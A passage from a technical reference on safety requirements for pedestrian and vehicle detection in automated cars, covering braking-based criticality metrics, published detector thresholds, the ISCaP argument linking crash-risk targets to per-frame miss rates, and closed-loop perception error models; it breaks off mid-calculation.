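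A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so the impact speed rises quickly when detection is late. If the five detections begin one frame too late, at 28.6 m instead of 30 m, the car hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h. If they begin three frames too late, it hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, offer a way to put a number on this. They score a missed object by the hardest braking that the car would have needed, at any moment during the miss, to avoid it. For a stationary pedestrian at range $R$ and a reaction time $t$, the braking needed is

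$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - vt)}.$$

Applied to the car in the example, with its full second of confirmation and delay, the formula gives these values.

| Range when the detections begin | Braking needed at 50 km/h | Can the car stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 1.7 m/s² | Yes, gently |
| 50 m | 2.7 m/s² | Yes |
| 40 m | 3.7 m/s² | Yes, just, on a wet road |
| 30 m | 6.0 m/s² | Only on a dry road |
| 25 m | 8.7 m/s² | No |
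| 20 m | 15.8 m/s² | No |

The required braking depends heavily on the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set to 0.3 s for the delay between sensor and brakes. At that value, a pedestrian at 25 m requires braking of only 4.6 m/s², which the car can manage on a dry road. Once the tracker's half second and the longer brake delay are included, the required braking exceeds what the car can achieve. Anyone who uses the metric should therefore use their own car's reaction time.

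LiDAR detection gets harder with distance because the number of laser pulses a pedestrian reflects falls with the square of the distance. With a pulse every 0.2° horizontally and every 0.4° vertically, an adult 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide reflects about 87 pulses at 20 m, 22 at 40 m and 7 at 70 m. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark of roadside sensors, shows the effect of distance on detecting vehicles. A 16-beam LiDAR met the benchmark's criteria for motor vehicles up to 20 m away, but ordinary cars beyond 60 m required 128 beams. A sensor on a car scans the road from a lower angle, so the exact limits will differ.

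Averaging detection performance over all distances hides how it declines with distance. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues tested a camera-based network on 1,196 simulated pedestrians up to 120 m away. The overlap between the network's output and the pedestrians' true outlines fell roughly linearly with distance, so the overall average was not representative of either near or far pedestrians. They proposed instead specifying a distance within which the network must detect every pedestrian, and they found a detection threshold that met this requirement on their test set. That set was small and simulated, with constant weather.

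An invented comparison shows how an average can mislead a buyer. Two detectors process the same 10,000 views of pedestrians.

| Range | Views of pedestrians | Found by detector A | Found by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 5,000 | 4,950 (99%) | 4,950 (99%) |
| 20–40 m | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,940 (97%) |
| 40–80 m | 3,000 | 2,460 (82%) | 2,100 (70%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,010 (90.1%) | 8,990 (89.9%) |

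Detector A has the better average, but it misses almost seven times as many pedestrians as B between 20 and 40 m, where the car has to confirm them. B is weaker beyond 40 m, so the car will more often have to brake firmly, which is somewhat less comfortable and risks a rear-end collision.

### Thresholds in published safety cases

Government rules tend to set tests for the whole car, so a developer still has to work out what those tests imply for the detector. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes a test in which an obstructed pedestrian crosses the road. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), in the Federal Register, corrected that test. According to SEMA News, braking systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Three published examples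 give figures for the detector itself.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets requirements for a car with a stereo camera approaching a UK pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it. The detector may miss each pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, and it must place them within 50 cm of their true position.

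They justified the 50 m by assuming comfortable braking from 60 km/h on a damp road, with the car losing 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and, by the usual formula, travels only 25 m. It would cover 50 m in that time if it never slowed down, which may be how the figure arose. The requirement is still usable because the extra 25 m gives the car 1.5 s to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, but a safety case should give that as the reason. The one-in-five rule is based on the camera's rate of 30 frames a second, at which the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The 50 cm is a judgement of how much margin is enough.

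*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK is for country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h. Its radar tracks objects, and when a collision is less than 4 s away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. For those cases, the network's miss rate "shall not exceed 7% within 50 m". In 99% of five-frame sequences, the network may miss any given pedestrian within 80 m in at most one frame.

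Borg and colleagues report that an earlier paper led by Henriksson inspired their 7% figure and their limit on false positives. They took the requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 m from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning, and checked it for SMIRK by analysis and system tests. They took the 4 s from an earlier braking system and compared it with braking distances. A car travelling at 70 km/h covers 78 m in 4 s, which fits the required 80 m.

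SMIRK adapts the five-frame rule and the 50 cm requirement from Gauerhof and colleagues, but its camera delivers 10 frames a second instead of 30. One permitted miss therefore lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 1.9 m, so the original reason for tolerating it is weaker. The rule is also stricter than the 7% miss-rate limit beside it. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would break the rule in about 4% of sequences, and it would need a miss rate near 3% to stay within the permitted 1%.

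Hawkins's stop-sign example for PAS 8800 starts at the vehicle level instead, with a safety analysis that sets the permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car will encounter over the same distance gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and decision software determine how many times the car must detect each sign, and its speed and brakes determine how far away it must do so. The resulting requirement is that the detector must find the sign "in 95% of frames where a stop sign exists within 80 metres". A pedestrian detector's requirements should be derived in the same order. But Hawkins gives neither the permitted number per 1,000 miles nor the calculation, so nobody can check that the 95% follows from it.

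Later in the example, Hawkins combines the limits on misses, false detections and position into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which loses information. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of detections that are real and recall is the share of real signs that are detected. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one scores 0.90, yet it misses twice as many as the 95% requirement allows. Hawkins says the developer must justify the threshold against the three original limits, but testing those limits directly would be simpler.

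| Example | Limit on misses | Limit on false positives | Basis of the limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauerhof and colleagues | 1 frame in 5, at 50 m | None | Reasoning from the camera's frame rate |
| Borg and colleagues | 7% within 50 m; 1 frame in 5 within 80 m, in 99% of sequences | 0.1% per image within 80 m | Earlier papers |
| Hawkins | 5% of frames within 80 m | 1% of frames | Vehicle-level analysis, without the figures |

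All three concern cameras, and one concerns road signs, which do not move. A developer of a LiDAR pedestrian detector can reuse the reasoning but should recalculate every number.

### Metrics that weigh errors by their consequences

Several groups have proposed replacing plain recall with scores that count dangerous errors more heavily. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) weighted each object by how far away it was, how closely it would pass the car, and how soon. They compared nine 3D detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In several settings, the detector that ranked best by the usual measure did not rank best by theirs.

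The usual scores also rate a box that is too far away the same as one that is too near by the same distance. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, point out that the first error is more dangerous, because the planner then overestimates how much room the car has. Their score rewards a box that covers the true object as seen from the car and lies no farther away than the object. In an earlier simulation study, a measure that included this score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. This is good evidence for using the measure to choose between detectors, but it does not establish what score is safe enough.

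Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of the errors in two public datasets fell below their criticality thresholds, meaning that they called for little or no extra effort from the car. But in the same data, one detector failed to match a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 s, and a phantom object persisted for 19 s. Kaul and colleagues present the metrics as a way to search for serious errors, not as a replacement for tests in which the car reacts.

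Some metrics give extra weight to the worst error in a scene. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections. Its precision was 100% and its recall 56%, but its safety score was zero because it missed a cyclist at risk of a fatal collision. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) uses graded weights, counting the worst object 16 times as much as an ordinary one and the second worst four times as much. It also estimates injury from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age.

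Gamerdinger and colleagues treat a pedestrian as fully critical within a circle whose radius is the distance the person can walk in 4 s, about 5 to 6 m. This radius describes where the pedestrian might go, but it is too short to serve as a detection distance because a car at 50 km/h covers it in 0.4 s. The factors of 16 and four reflect a sensible priority, but nobody has derived them from injury data. Weighted scores like these help engineers rank detectors and find bad misses. A safety-case requirement is easier to defend if it sets distances, frames and miss rates separately, because a reviewer can trace each one to the car's braking performance or to a risk target.

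### Choices that change the result

Two teams can test the same detector on the same data and report different recall. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the decisions that cause the difference, and the requirement should state most of them.

Many benchmarks leave out people who are largely hidden. A standard subset for camera-based detectors counts only pedestrians who are at least 65% visible, and Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which this subset leaves out a person standing directly in front of the car. Among LiDAR datasets, nuScenes discards labels for objects that returned no LiDAR or radar points, as Lyssenko and colleagues mention in their 2024 paper. A person in a black coat who reflects nothing would then be dropped from the test instead of counted as a miss. It is safer to exclude people only when something solid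 blocks the line of sight.

Height and posture matter for a similar reason. With the sensor described above, a child 1 m tall and 0.3 m wide reflects about 8 pulses at 40 m, roughly as many as an adult at 70 m. A test set of mostly adults will not reveal this difference unless the requirement specifies separate figures. SMIRK's requirements cover upright pedestrians of all sizes but exclude people who sit or lie on the road. That is acceptable in a demonstrator, but a driverless car in a town will eventually encounter someone who has fallen.

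The rule for matching a detection to a pedestrian deserves the same care. In an example from Hoss, a detector locates the rear of a truck correctly but makes the box too short, and common matching rules would count this as both a miss and a false positive. Some benchmarks never match objects of different classes, so a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist also counts as a miss. For emergency braking, a matching rule should accept any label that makes the car stop and should limit how far beyond the pedestrian the box may be. A box 50 cm too near only makes the car stop early, but if the box is 50 cm too far away, a car that plans to stop exactly at the pedestrian makes contact at about 9 km/h on a dry road.

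Hoss also recommends using the time when the detector delivers its output rather than the time of the measurement. Otherwise, a slow detector's detections count even if they reach the planner too late.

The requirement needs both a per-frame and a per-encounter part. Whether the car stops depends on the whole encounter, since five detections spread over fifteen frames may come too late. Per-frame recall by range band is easier to measure and is the only part a single-frame certificate can support.

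Finally, a safety case that limits misses must also limit false positives, because a developer can raise recall just by lowering the score threshold. SMIRK allows one false positive in 1,000 images. At 10 frames a second, that would mean one every 100 seconds if the camera network ran all the time, but it runs only when the radar reports an imminent collision, so the real rate is much lower. Hawkins's limit of 1% of frames would mean one false detection every 10 seconds at the same frame rate, and the software downstream would have to filter out nearly all of them. Feifel and colleagues distinguish duplicate boxes around a real pedestrian, which do little harm, from "ghost" detections where there is nobody. For the car in the example, the limit should apply to ghosts that last long enough for the tracker to confirm them.

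### A requirement for the example car

The requirement below is for speeds up to 50 km/h on dry and wet streets. It starts from the 38 m for a wet road and adds 2.8 m for two missed frames, 2 m of clearance, and 2 m because the LiDAR sits that far behind the bumper, for a rounded total of 45 m from the sensor. The car takes seven frames to get from 45 m to 35 m, and the tracker has to confirm the pedestrian within that stretch. For pedestrians walking towards the car in its lane, both limits rise by 6 to 7 m.

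| Range from the LiDAR | Purpose of the detections | Minimum recall |
|---|---|---|
| 45–70 m | Allow gentle braking | 80% |
| 35–45 m | Confirm the track in time to stop on a wet road | 97% |
| Under 35 m | Keep the track, and find people who step out late | 99% |

The following rules complete it.

1. The test counts every pedestrian who could reach the car's path before the car does, moving at up to 4 m/s, if at least half of the person's body has a clear line of sight to the LiDAR. The number of laser returns plays no part.
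2. A detection matches if the nearest point of its box is at most 0.5 m farther from the car than the pedestrian's nearest point, at most 1.5 m nearer, and at most 0.5 m to the side. Any label for a road user is acceptable.
3. If a pedestrian is visible from 45 m onwards, the tracker confirms the person before the car is within 35 m, in at least 99% of encounters. If the pedestrian first becomes visible at a shorter range, the tracker confirms the person within seven frames, again in at least 99% of encounters.
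4. The detector meets the table and rule 3 separately for standing adults, children under 1.2 m, wheelchair users, and people sitting or lying on the road.
5. The tracker confirms at most one pedestrian per 100 hours of driving where nobody is within 2 m and the car would brake harder than 3 m/s².

A test engineer could apply these rules to labelled recordings without further explanation. The distances come from the car's speed, brakes and tracker. The percentages and the limit on false tracks are placeholders until better values can be derived from a crash-risk target. These values will also determine how many encounters the test needs.

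A developer with certificates can report certified recall next to ordinary recall for each row of the table if the certificates use the matching rule above and the ranges agree. The certificates by Huang and colleagues, for example, cover a vehicle 10 to 15 m ahead, which is about how far the car in the example travels at 50 km/h before its brakes begin to act.

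## From a crash-risk target to a per-frame error rate

Replacing the placeholder percentages in the example requirement means calculating a miss rate from an acceptable number of crashes. Salay and colleagues pointed out that published safety cases omit this calculation. Safety cases for whole vehicles state their requirements as crash rates, while those for machine-learned components use detection scores, and no argument links the two.

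Salay and colleagues illustrate the gap with safety case templates that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2021. One sample claim is that the vehicle will have no more than 89 crashes per million miles. Another is that an image detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nobody can tell from these two claims whether 87% is much better or much worse than the crash limit requires.

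Salay's group at the University of Waterloo and engineers at DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier, designed the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a GSN template for the linking argument. This is the part of a safety case that connects a vehicle-level risk target to the error rates of the perception component. Almost every claim in the template is an upper limit on a probability, and each step uses ordinary probability rules to combine the limits from lower-level claims into a limit for the claim above them. The template assumes that the rest of the car works as designed, so crashes caused by brake failure, for example, belong elsewhere in the safety case.

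### How ISCaP breaks down the crash probability

The basic unit is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that can cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic may pull out in front of an approaching car if its detector misses that car for enough frames or places it too far away.

For each frame, ISCaP limits the probability that the car crashes because of a misperception:

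$$P(\text{crash}) \le R + \sum_i E_i \, M_i \, C_i$$

The sum runs over all the patterns the developer has identified.

- $E_i$ is the exposure, the probability that a given frame is the end of situation $i$.
- $M_i$ is the pattern rate, the probability that the hazardous errors occur in that situation.
- $C_i$ is the crash rate, the probability of a crash when both the situation and the errors occur.
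- $R$ is an allowance for patterns that nobody identified.

The product is a valid limit only if the pattern occurs in every crash that misperception can cause in situation $i$. The developer has to support that claim separately, for instance by simulating many random versions of the situation and checking that every crash contained the pattern.

Exposure and crash rate depend mainly on the roads and the car, so a better detector improves the result mostly through $M_i$. This is also the hardest factor to measure, because a good detector rarely produces a hazardous sequence. ISCaP therefore splits it by perception conditions, such as rain or an unusual paint colour, which affect the detector without changing what the car has to do:

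$$M_i = \sum_j Q_{ij} \, M_{ij}$$

Here $Q_{ij}$ is the share of cases of situation $i$ in which condition $j$ holds, and $M_{ij}$ is the pattern rate under that condition.

The last step connects sequences to single frames, because test engineers usually score a detector one frame at a time. A "linking expression" converts the per-frame error rate $p_{ij}$ into a limit on $M_{ij}$. A per-frame certificate could be used only in this step, as evidence about $p_{ij}$.

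The correct formula for converting a crash-risk target into a per-frame error rate depends on what causes the errors. Salay and colleagues compare two reasons why a detector might misplace an oncoming car. Raindrops interfere with each frame separately, so an error in one frame does little to predict an error in the next. A car body that reflects laser light badly will still reflect it badly a tenth of a second later, so the errors cluster in consecutive frames.

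When the developer retrains the detector, only the per-frame error rates need new tests. The argument's structure and the test sets can stay the same, and a spreadsheet can recompute the higher-level limits.

### Dividing the risk budget

Because the patterns' contributions sum to $P(\text{crash})$, the developer can divide the limit on $P(\text{crash})$ among the patterns. The patterns must not overlap, or the sum would count some crashes twice. If two situations can occur together, the developer makes the combination a separate pattern.

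The total has to come from the vehicle-level safety case. *Risk Management Core* (2023) derives it for a fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin. It combines accident data with an estimate of the total hours driven in the city to get the number of crosswalk deaths per driving hour, and the vans must have a lower rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) instead takes an aerospace figure, 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, as the total for an emergency-braking vision system and divides it among failure modes, weighting each by its exposure. A figure from traffic data is easier to defend for a road vehicle because a reviewer can compare it with the risk people already face on the same streets.

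An annex of ISO 21448 also gives an example of factorising a risk target. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises this example for misusing conditional probabilities and lacking an aggregation step. ISCaP avoids both problems by stating what each probability is conditional on and summing over the patterns.

The allowance $R$ is hard to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6% for everything else. But the list describes crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so the developer has to multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to the budget.

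### The published example: a stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern in full, with PointPillars as the detector and a stopped car ahead. The test data came from KITTI, a public dataset they describe as daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small German city. The approaching car should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 m behind the stopped car.

The hazard is an interruption in braking. In an analysis using physics and simulation, the shortest interruption that could cause a crash lasts 0.48 s and begins 19.65 m from the stopped car, when gentle braking has already slowed the approaching car to about 7.9 m/s. If the approaching car then stops detecting the stopped car and accelerates as hard as it can, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, and stopping takes almost all of its emergency braking of 2.86 m/s².

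The tracker drops the car only after nine misses in a row, and the 0.48 s interruption that follows lasts five more frames, so the minimum is 14 missed frames. Gentle braking from 40 km/h takes 5.5 s, or 55 frames. The pattern is therefore defined as 14 or more misses among at most 55 frames, in any order. This definition includes harmless sequences, such as two separate runs of nine misses, which makes the limit more cautious.

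If each frame is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, the chance of the pattern is

$$M = \sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k} p^k (1-p)^{55-k}.$$

To estimate $p$, they ran PointPillars on KITTI frames with a car ahead, whether moving or stopped. They separated out crowded scenes, with more than 10 objects within 40 m, because they expected more misses there. For a miss share $m$ in $N$ frames, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval:

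$$p = m + 2.58\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share missed, $m$ | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, $p$ | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
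| Contribution to the pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to a pattern rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. For the crash rate, Salay and colleagues used the most cautious value, 1. For the exposure, they assumed an intersection every 500 m and a stopped car at each one. The car travels 1.11 m per frame, so one frame in 450 ends such an approach, which gives an exposure of 0.0022. Multiplying the three values gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The allowance $R$ is added to this, but they left it open because they had analysed only one pattern.

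The printed definition of the metric contains a mistake that matters for anyone reusing the method. It gives the share of frames in which the detector does not make the hazardous error, which would be 0.948 for normal scenes. The case study correctly uses the share of misses, 0.052.

### What the result means on the road

Salay and colleagues stop at the per-frame figure. The calculations that follow are this reference's own.

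At 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the upper limit is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. A taxi in service for ten hours a day would run that long in less than two weeks. The figure rests on several cautious assumptions, so the real rate could be much lower. But a safety case can rely only on what its evidence supports, and one crash every 125 hours from a single pattern is far too many.

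The assumption of independent misses works in the other direction. Suppose the detector misses some stopped cars in every frame and never misses the others. The chance of 14 misses is then simply the chance that the car ahead is one of those it misses:

$$0.973 \times 0.067 + 0.043 \times 0.110 \approx 0.07$$

This is about 700 times the published pattern rate, and the limit becomes 5.6 crashes an hour. Nobody would expect a working detector to behave this badly, and models of errors that persist over time can describe the cases in between. The KITTI test can't show where PointPillars lies between the two extremes, because it scored each frame separately. The 80 or so misses could come from ordinary cars that the detector would have found a moment later, or from cars it would have kept missing.

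Salay and colleagues have the same doubt. They consider it appropriate to assume independence for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because if the detector misses a car in one frame because of its appearance, it will probably miss it in all later frames. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and atypical cars. Even rare atypical cars can push the pattern rate over the published limit. If the detector persistently misses one stopped car in 1,000, the pattern rate is at least 0.001, ten times that limit.

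Persistent misses probably account for nearly all of the real risk here. If misses were independent and occurred at the published rates, the tracker would miss the car nine times in a row, and so drop it, in fewer than one approach in 100 million. Counting 14 misses in any order is very cautious for independent errors but does not protect against persistent ones.

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the pattern rate, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in normal scenes. The reason is the small sample of 67 crowded frames, in which a share of 0.045 means three misses. If the detector missed the same share in 670 crowded frames, the published method would produce a limit almost nine times lower.

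Three misses are also too few for the published approximate confidence interval to be reliable. An exact binomial interval for 3 misses in 67 frames has an upper end of about 0.154 instead of 0.110. With that value, the overall pattern rate is about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or 16 times the published rate, even if all misses are independent. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of misses behind each rate.

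### Later work and industrial practice

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) extended the method from perception to any component of the driving system. It replaced misperception patterns with "hazardous error patterns", which can also describe errors in prediction or planning, and added arguments at the vehicle and system levels. It also linked the length of a braking interruption to the severity of the crash. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 s are harmless, and only those totalling more than 3.57 s can cause a crash in the most severe class. A developer can therefore set a stricter limit for the longer interruptions.

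They tested the approach on real driving software with a LiDAR detector in a detailed simulator. Their model predicted the car could tolerate 16 missed frames. They then removed 23 to 27 consecutive detections at the worst possible moment and ran each case 100 times. With 23 missed frames there were no crashes, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time. The model was cautious mainly because it assumed maximum acceleration during the interruption, which the real software did not use.

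For this car, the dangerous pattern is 24 or more misses within 56 frames. If misses are independent and occur at the rates in the KITTI example, raising the threshold from 14 misses in 55 frames to 24 in 56 would reduce the pattern rate from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If the misses all occur together, the rate stays at 0.07. A more tolerant tracker or planner therefore protects very well against scattered misses but hardly at all against a car that the detector never recognises.

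Aviation engineers face the same difficulty. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derived requirements for a camera system that warns taxiing pilots about no-entry signs. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system confirms a sign after detecting it in at least 6 of 12 images, so the binomial formula gives a maximum miss rate of 0.124 per image, which Pai rounds down to 0.1. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and concludes that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them.

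The per-image figure is not enough, even for setting requirements. A detector that always misses the same tenth of the signs meets the limit of 0.1 but fails in 10% of operations, 500 times the target. Pai also sets a requirement for the whole sequence, and the aircraft's safety depends on that one.

The framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system is a close industrial counterpart to ISCaP. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW used the framework for development and regulatory approval. They say that ISO 21448 is vague about how to break a vehicle-level target down to components, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done.

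Their first estimate of the injury rate in a situation multiplies four factors: how often the situation occurs, how likely the car is to behave dangerously in it, how likely that behavior is to lead to a collision, and how likely the collision is to injure someone. They use a second version for situations that last, such as following a truck, which the original ISCaP did not cover. For high-risk situations they use simulations instead of multiplying the factors, because the factors may depend on a common cause. Rain, for example, can impair both perception and braking, and multiplying two averages would then underestimate the risk.

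They also show why developers want to assume independence. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors failed 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Treating the failures as independent gives a predicted failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the whole system. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is hard for two of the sensors to detect, perhaps because of a dark coat at night, the failure rate is about ten times the predicted rate. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a person.

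### From stopped cars to pedestrians

For a pedestrian, the developer has to change nearly every term in the formula. Exposure depends on how often people enter the road, which varies by street and time of day. The perception conditions also differ, and *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists pose, clothing, lighting, occlusion and the density of pedestrian traffic among the features a specification may need to include. The miss rate $p$ also needs a separate value for each range band.

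A crash rate of 1 is still a sensible starting point. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that failures of the driving policy, the rules the car uses to choose its actions, affected accident risk far more than the other parameters studied. However, some of the experiments assumed that the policy had only a 0.1% chance of failing after a perception failure. The policy is unlikely to fail that rarely when perception has missed a pedestrian in the car's path.

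The pattern of misses changes most, because the tracker cannot bridge gaps for a pedestrian it has not yet confirmed. The example car needs five detections in the seven frames between 45 m and 35 m, so three misses are enough to delay braking too long on a wet road. If misses are independent and the per-frame miss probability $p$ is small, the pattern rate is about $35p^3$.

Suppose the developer allows this pattern to cause at most one crash per million hours, and the car meets a pedestrian who stays in its path once every ten hours. If the pattern always leads to a crash, it may occur in at most one such encounter in 100,000.

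| | Independent misses | Same pedestrians missed in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rate at the placeholder recall of 97% | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.03 |
| Crashes per million hours at that recall | 86 | 3,000 |
| Recall needed to stay within the budget | 99.3% | 99.999% |

The 97% placeholder is too low in either case. A good detector may be able to reach 99.3% recall between 35 and 45 m, but that is enough only if the misses are independent. The rule about whole encounters does not depend on that assumption, but the budget requires 99.999% for it instead of 99%.

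To support that figure with 95% confidence, a test would need about 300,000 representative encounters without a failure. The pedestrians don't have to be in danger, since anyone visible from 45 m onwards shows whether the tracker confirms people in time. If the car passes 20 such people an hour, the test takes 15,000 hours of driving, or about two weeks for a fleet of 100 cars each driving ten hours a day.

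When perception conditions describe people, summing over them can hide a high risk to a small group. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, and the tracker confirms wheelchair users too late in one encounter out of 500. These late confirmations would use only 40% of the budget, because wheelchair users are rare, but each wheelchair user would face 200 times the permitted average risk. The example requirement avoids this by applying its limits to each group separately. This makes the test much longer, because at that frequency 300,000 encounters with wheelchair users would take 7.5 million hours of ordinary driving. The developer would therefore have to stage or simulate most of them.

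False positives need their own pattern, which ends in a rear-end collision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) follows ISO 21448 and sets the acceptable rate for such collisions from traffic statistics, dividing the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With both patterns in the same budget, the developer can calculate how many rear-end collisions a lower detection threshold would add and how many pedestrian collisions it would prevent. The two kinds of collision should not count equally, because a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h is likely to suffer worse injuries than the occupants of a car hit from behind at the same speed. Salay and colleagues handle this by repeating the whole argument for each level of severity, with a separate budget for each.

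## Testing perception errors in the closed loop

The calculation from crash risk to miss rate assumes a fixed number of frames per encounter, but on the road that number depends on what the car does. Suppose a pedestrian stands 35 m ahead on a dry road and the detector misses the person for five frames. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 m in that time, leaving 28 m when it needs 30 m to stop. If the planner had already slowed the car to 30 km/h for a parked van, the car would travel only 4 m and have more than twice the distance it needs to stop.

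The car's reaction also changes what the sensors record next. A car that slows down gets more frames before it reaches a pedestrian, so it has more chances to correct an early missed detection. Closed-loop analysis includes this feedback, which is missing when recorded sensor data is replayed because the recorded car follows the same path whatever the detector outputs.

### A model that stands in for the sensors and the detector

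A perception error model lets a developer close the loop without simulating the sensors. Simulating every laser pulse and camera image takes a lot of computing, and detectors often behave differently on synthetic data. The model instead takes the true list of objects from a driving simulator and returns the list that the real perception system might have produced, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. The planner then acts on this list as it would on the road.

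In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues built such a model from public data and open-source software. They replayed the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes, each 20 s long, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They compared Apollo's output with the human labels, which exist for two frames a second, and counted a labelled object as detected if Apollo reported a matching object within 10 m.

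The error model divides the area around the car into 30° sectors and 10 m rings, and sorts the objects in each cell into four levels of visibility, because errors were expected to depend on where an object is and how much of it is visible. Each combination of cell and visibility level has seven fitted numbers. Two are the probabilities of detecting an object that was detected at the previous step and of detecting one that was missed. The other five define a normal distribution of position errors. They are the average and spread of the error in range, the average and spread of the error in angle, and the correlation between the range and angle errors.

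Some cells contained few objects or none. Piazzoni and colleagues filled these in with a statistical method that pulls each estimate towards those of neighbouring cells, more strongly where data are scarce. The resulting map is smooth, but a safety case should mark the cells that have no data of their own. For example, if the recordings contain no half-hidden person at 40 m, the model's miss rate for such a person is interpolated from neighbouring cells.

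They fitted three versions of the model, one for a front camera alone, one for LiDAR alone, and one for camera, LiDAR and radar together. They connected each version to Apollo's driving software in the SVL simulator and ran it 500 times in each of three scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian steps in front of the car. In the second, the car follows a slower vehicle, and the third combines the two. The table shows how often the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they considered as serious as a collision.

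| Sensors in the error model | Pedestrian | Slower vehicle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, LiDAR and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. The car failed because the camera model put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner did not predict a collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem, especially with a matching rule that accepts errors of up to 10 m.

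The last column shows the effect of the feedback. Adding a second obstacle made the camera-equipped car safer because it drove more slowly behind the other vehicle. A score computed from the detector's output alone could not have predicted this.

Where LiDAR had no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. That is far above what the example car's crash budget allows, so 500 runs can expose a bad sensor setup but can't show that a good one is safe enough. More runs without failures would lower this limit, but only for the modelled errors.

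### Misses that last

The two detection probabilities in each cell form a Markov chain, which is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Here the states are "detected" and "missed". Take a detector that misses 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing five particular frames in a row is

$$0.05^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another 80% of the time. The overall miss rate can still be 5%, as long as a detection is followed by a miss only about 1% of the time. The chance of five misses in a row becomes

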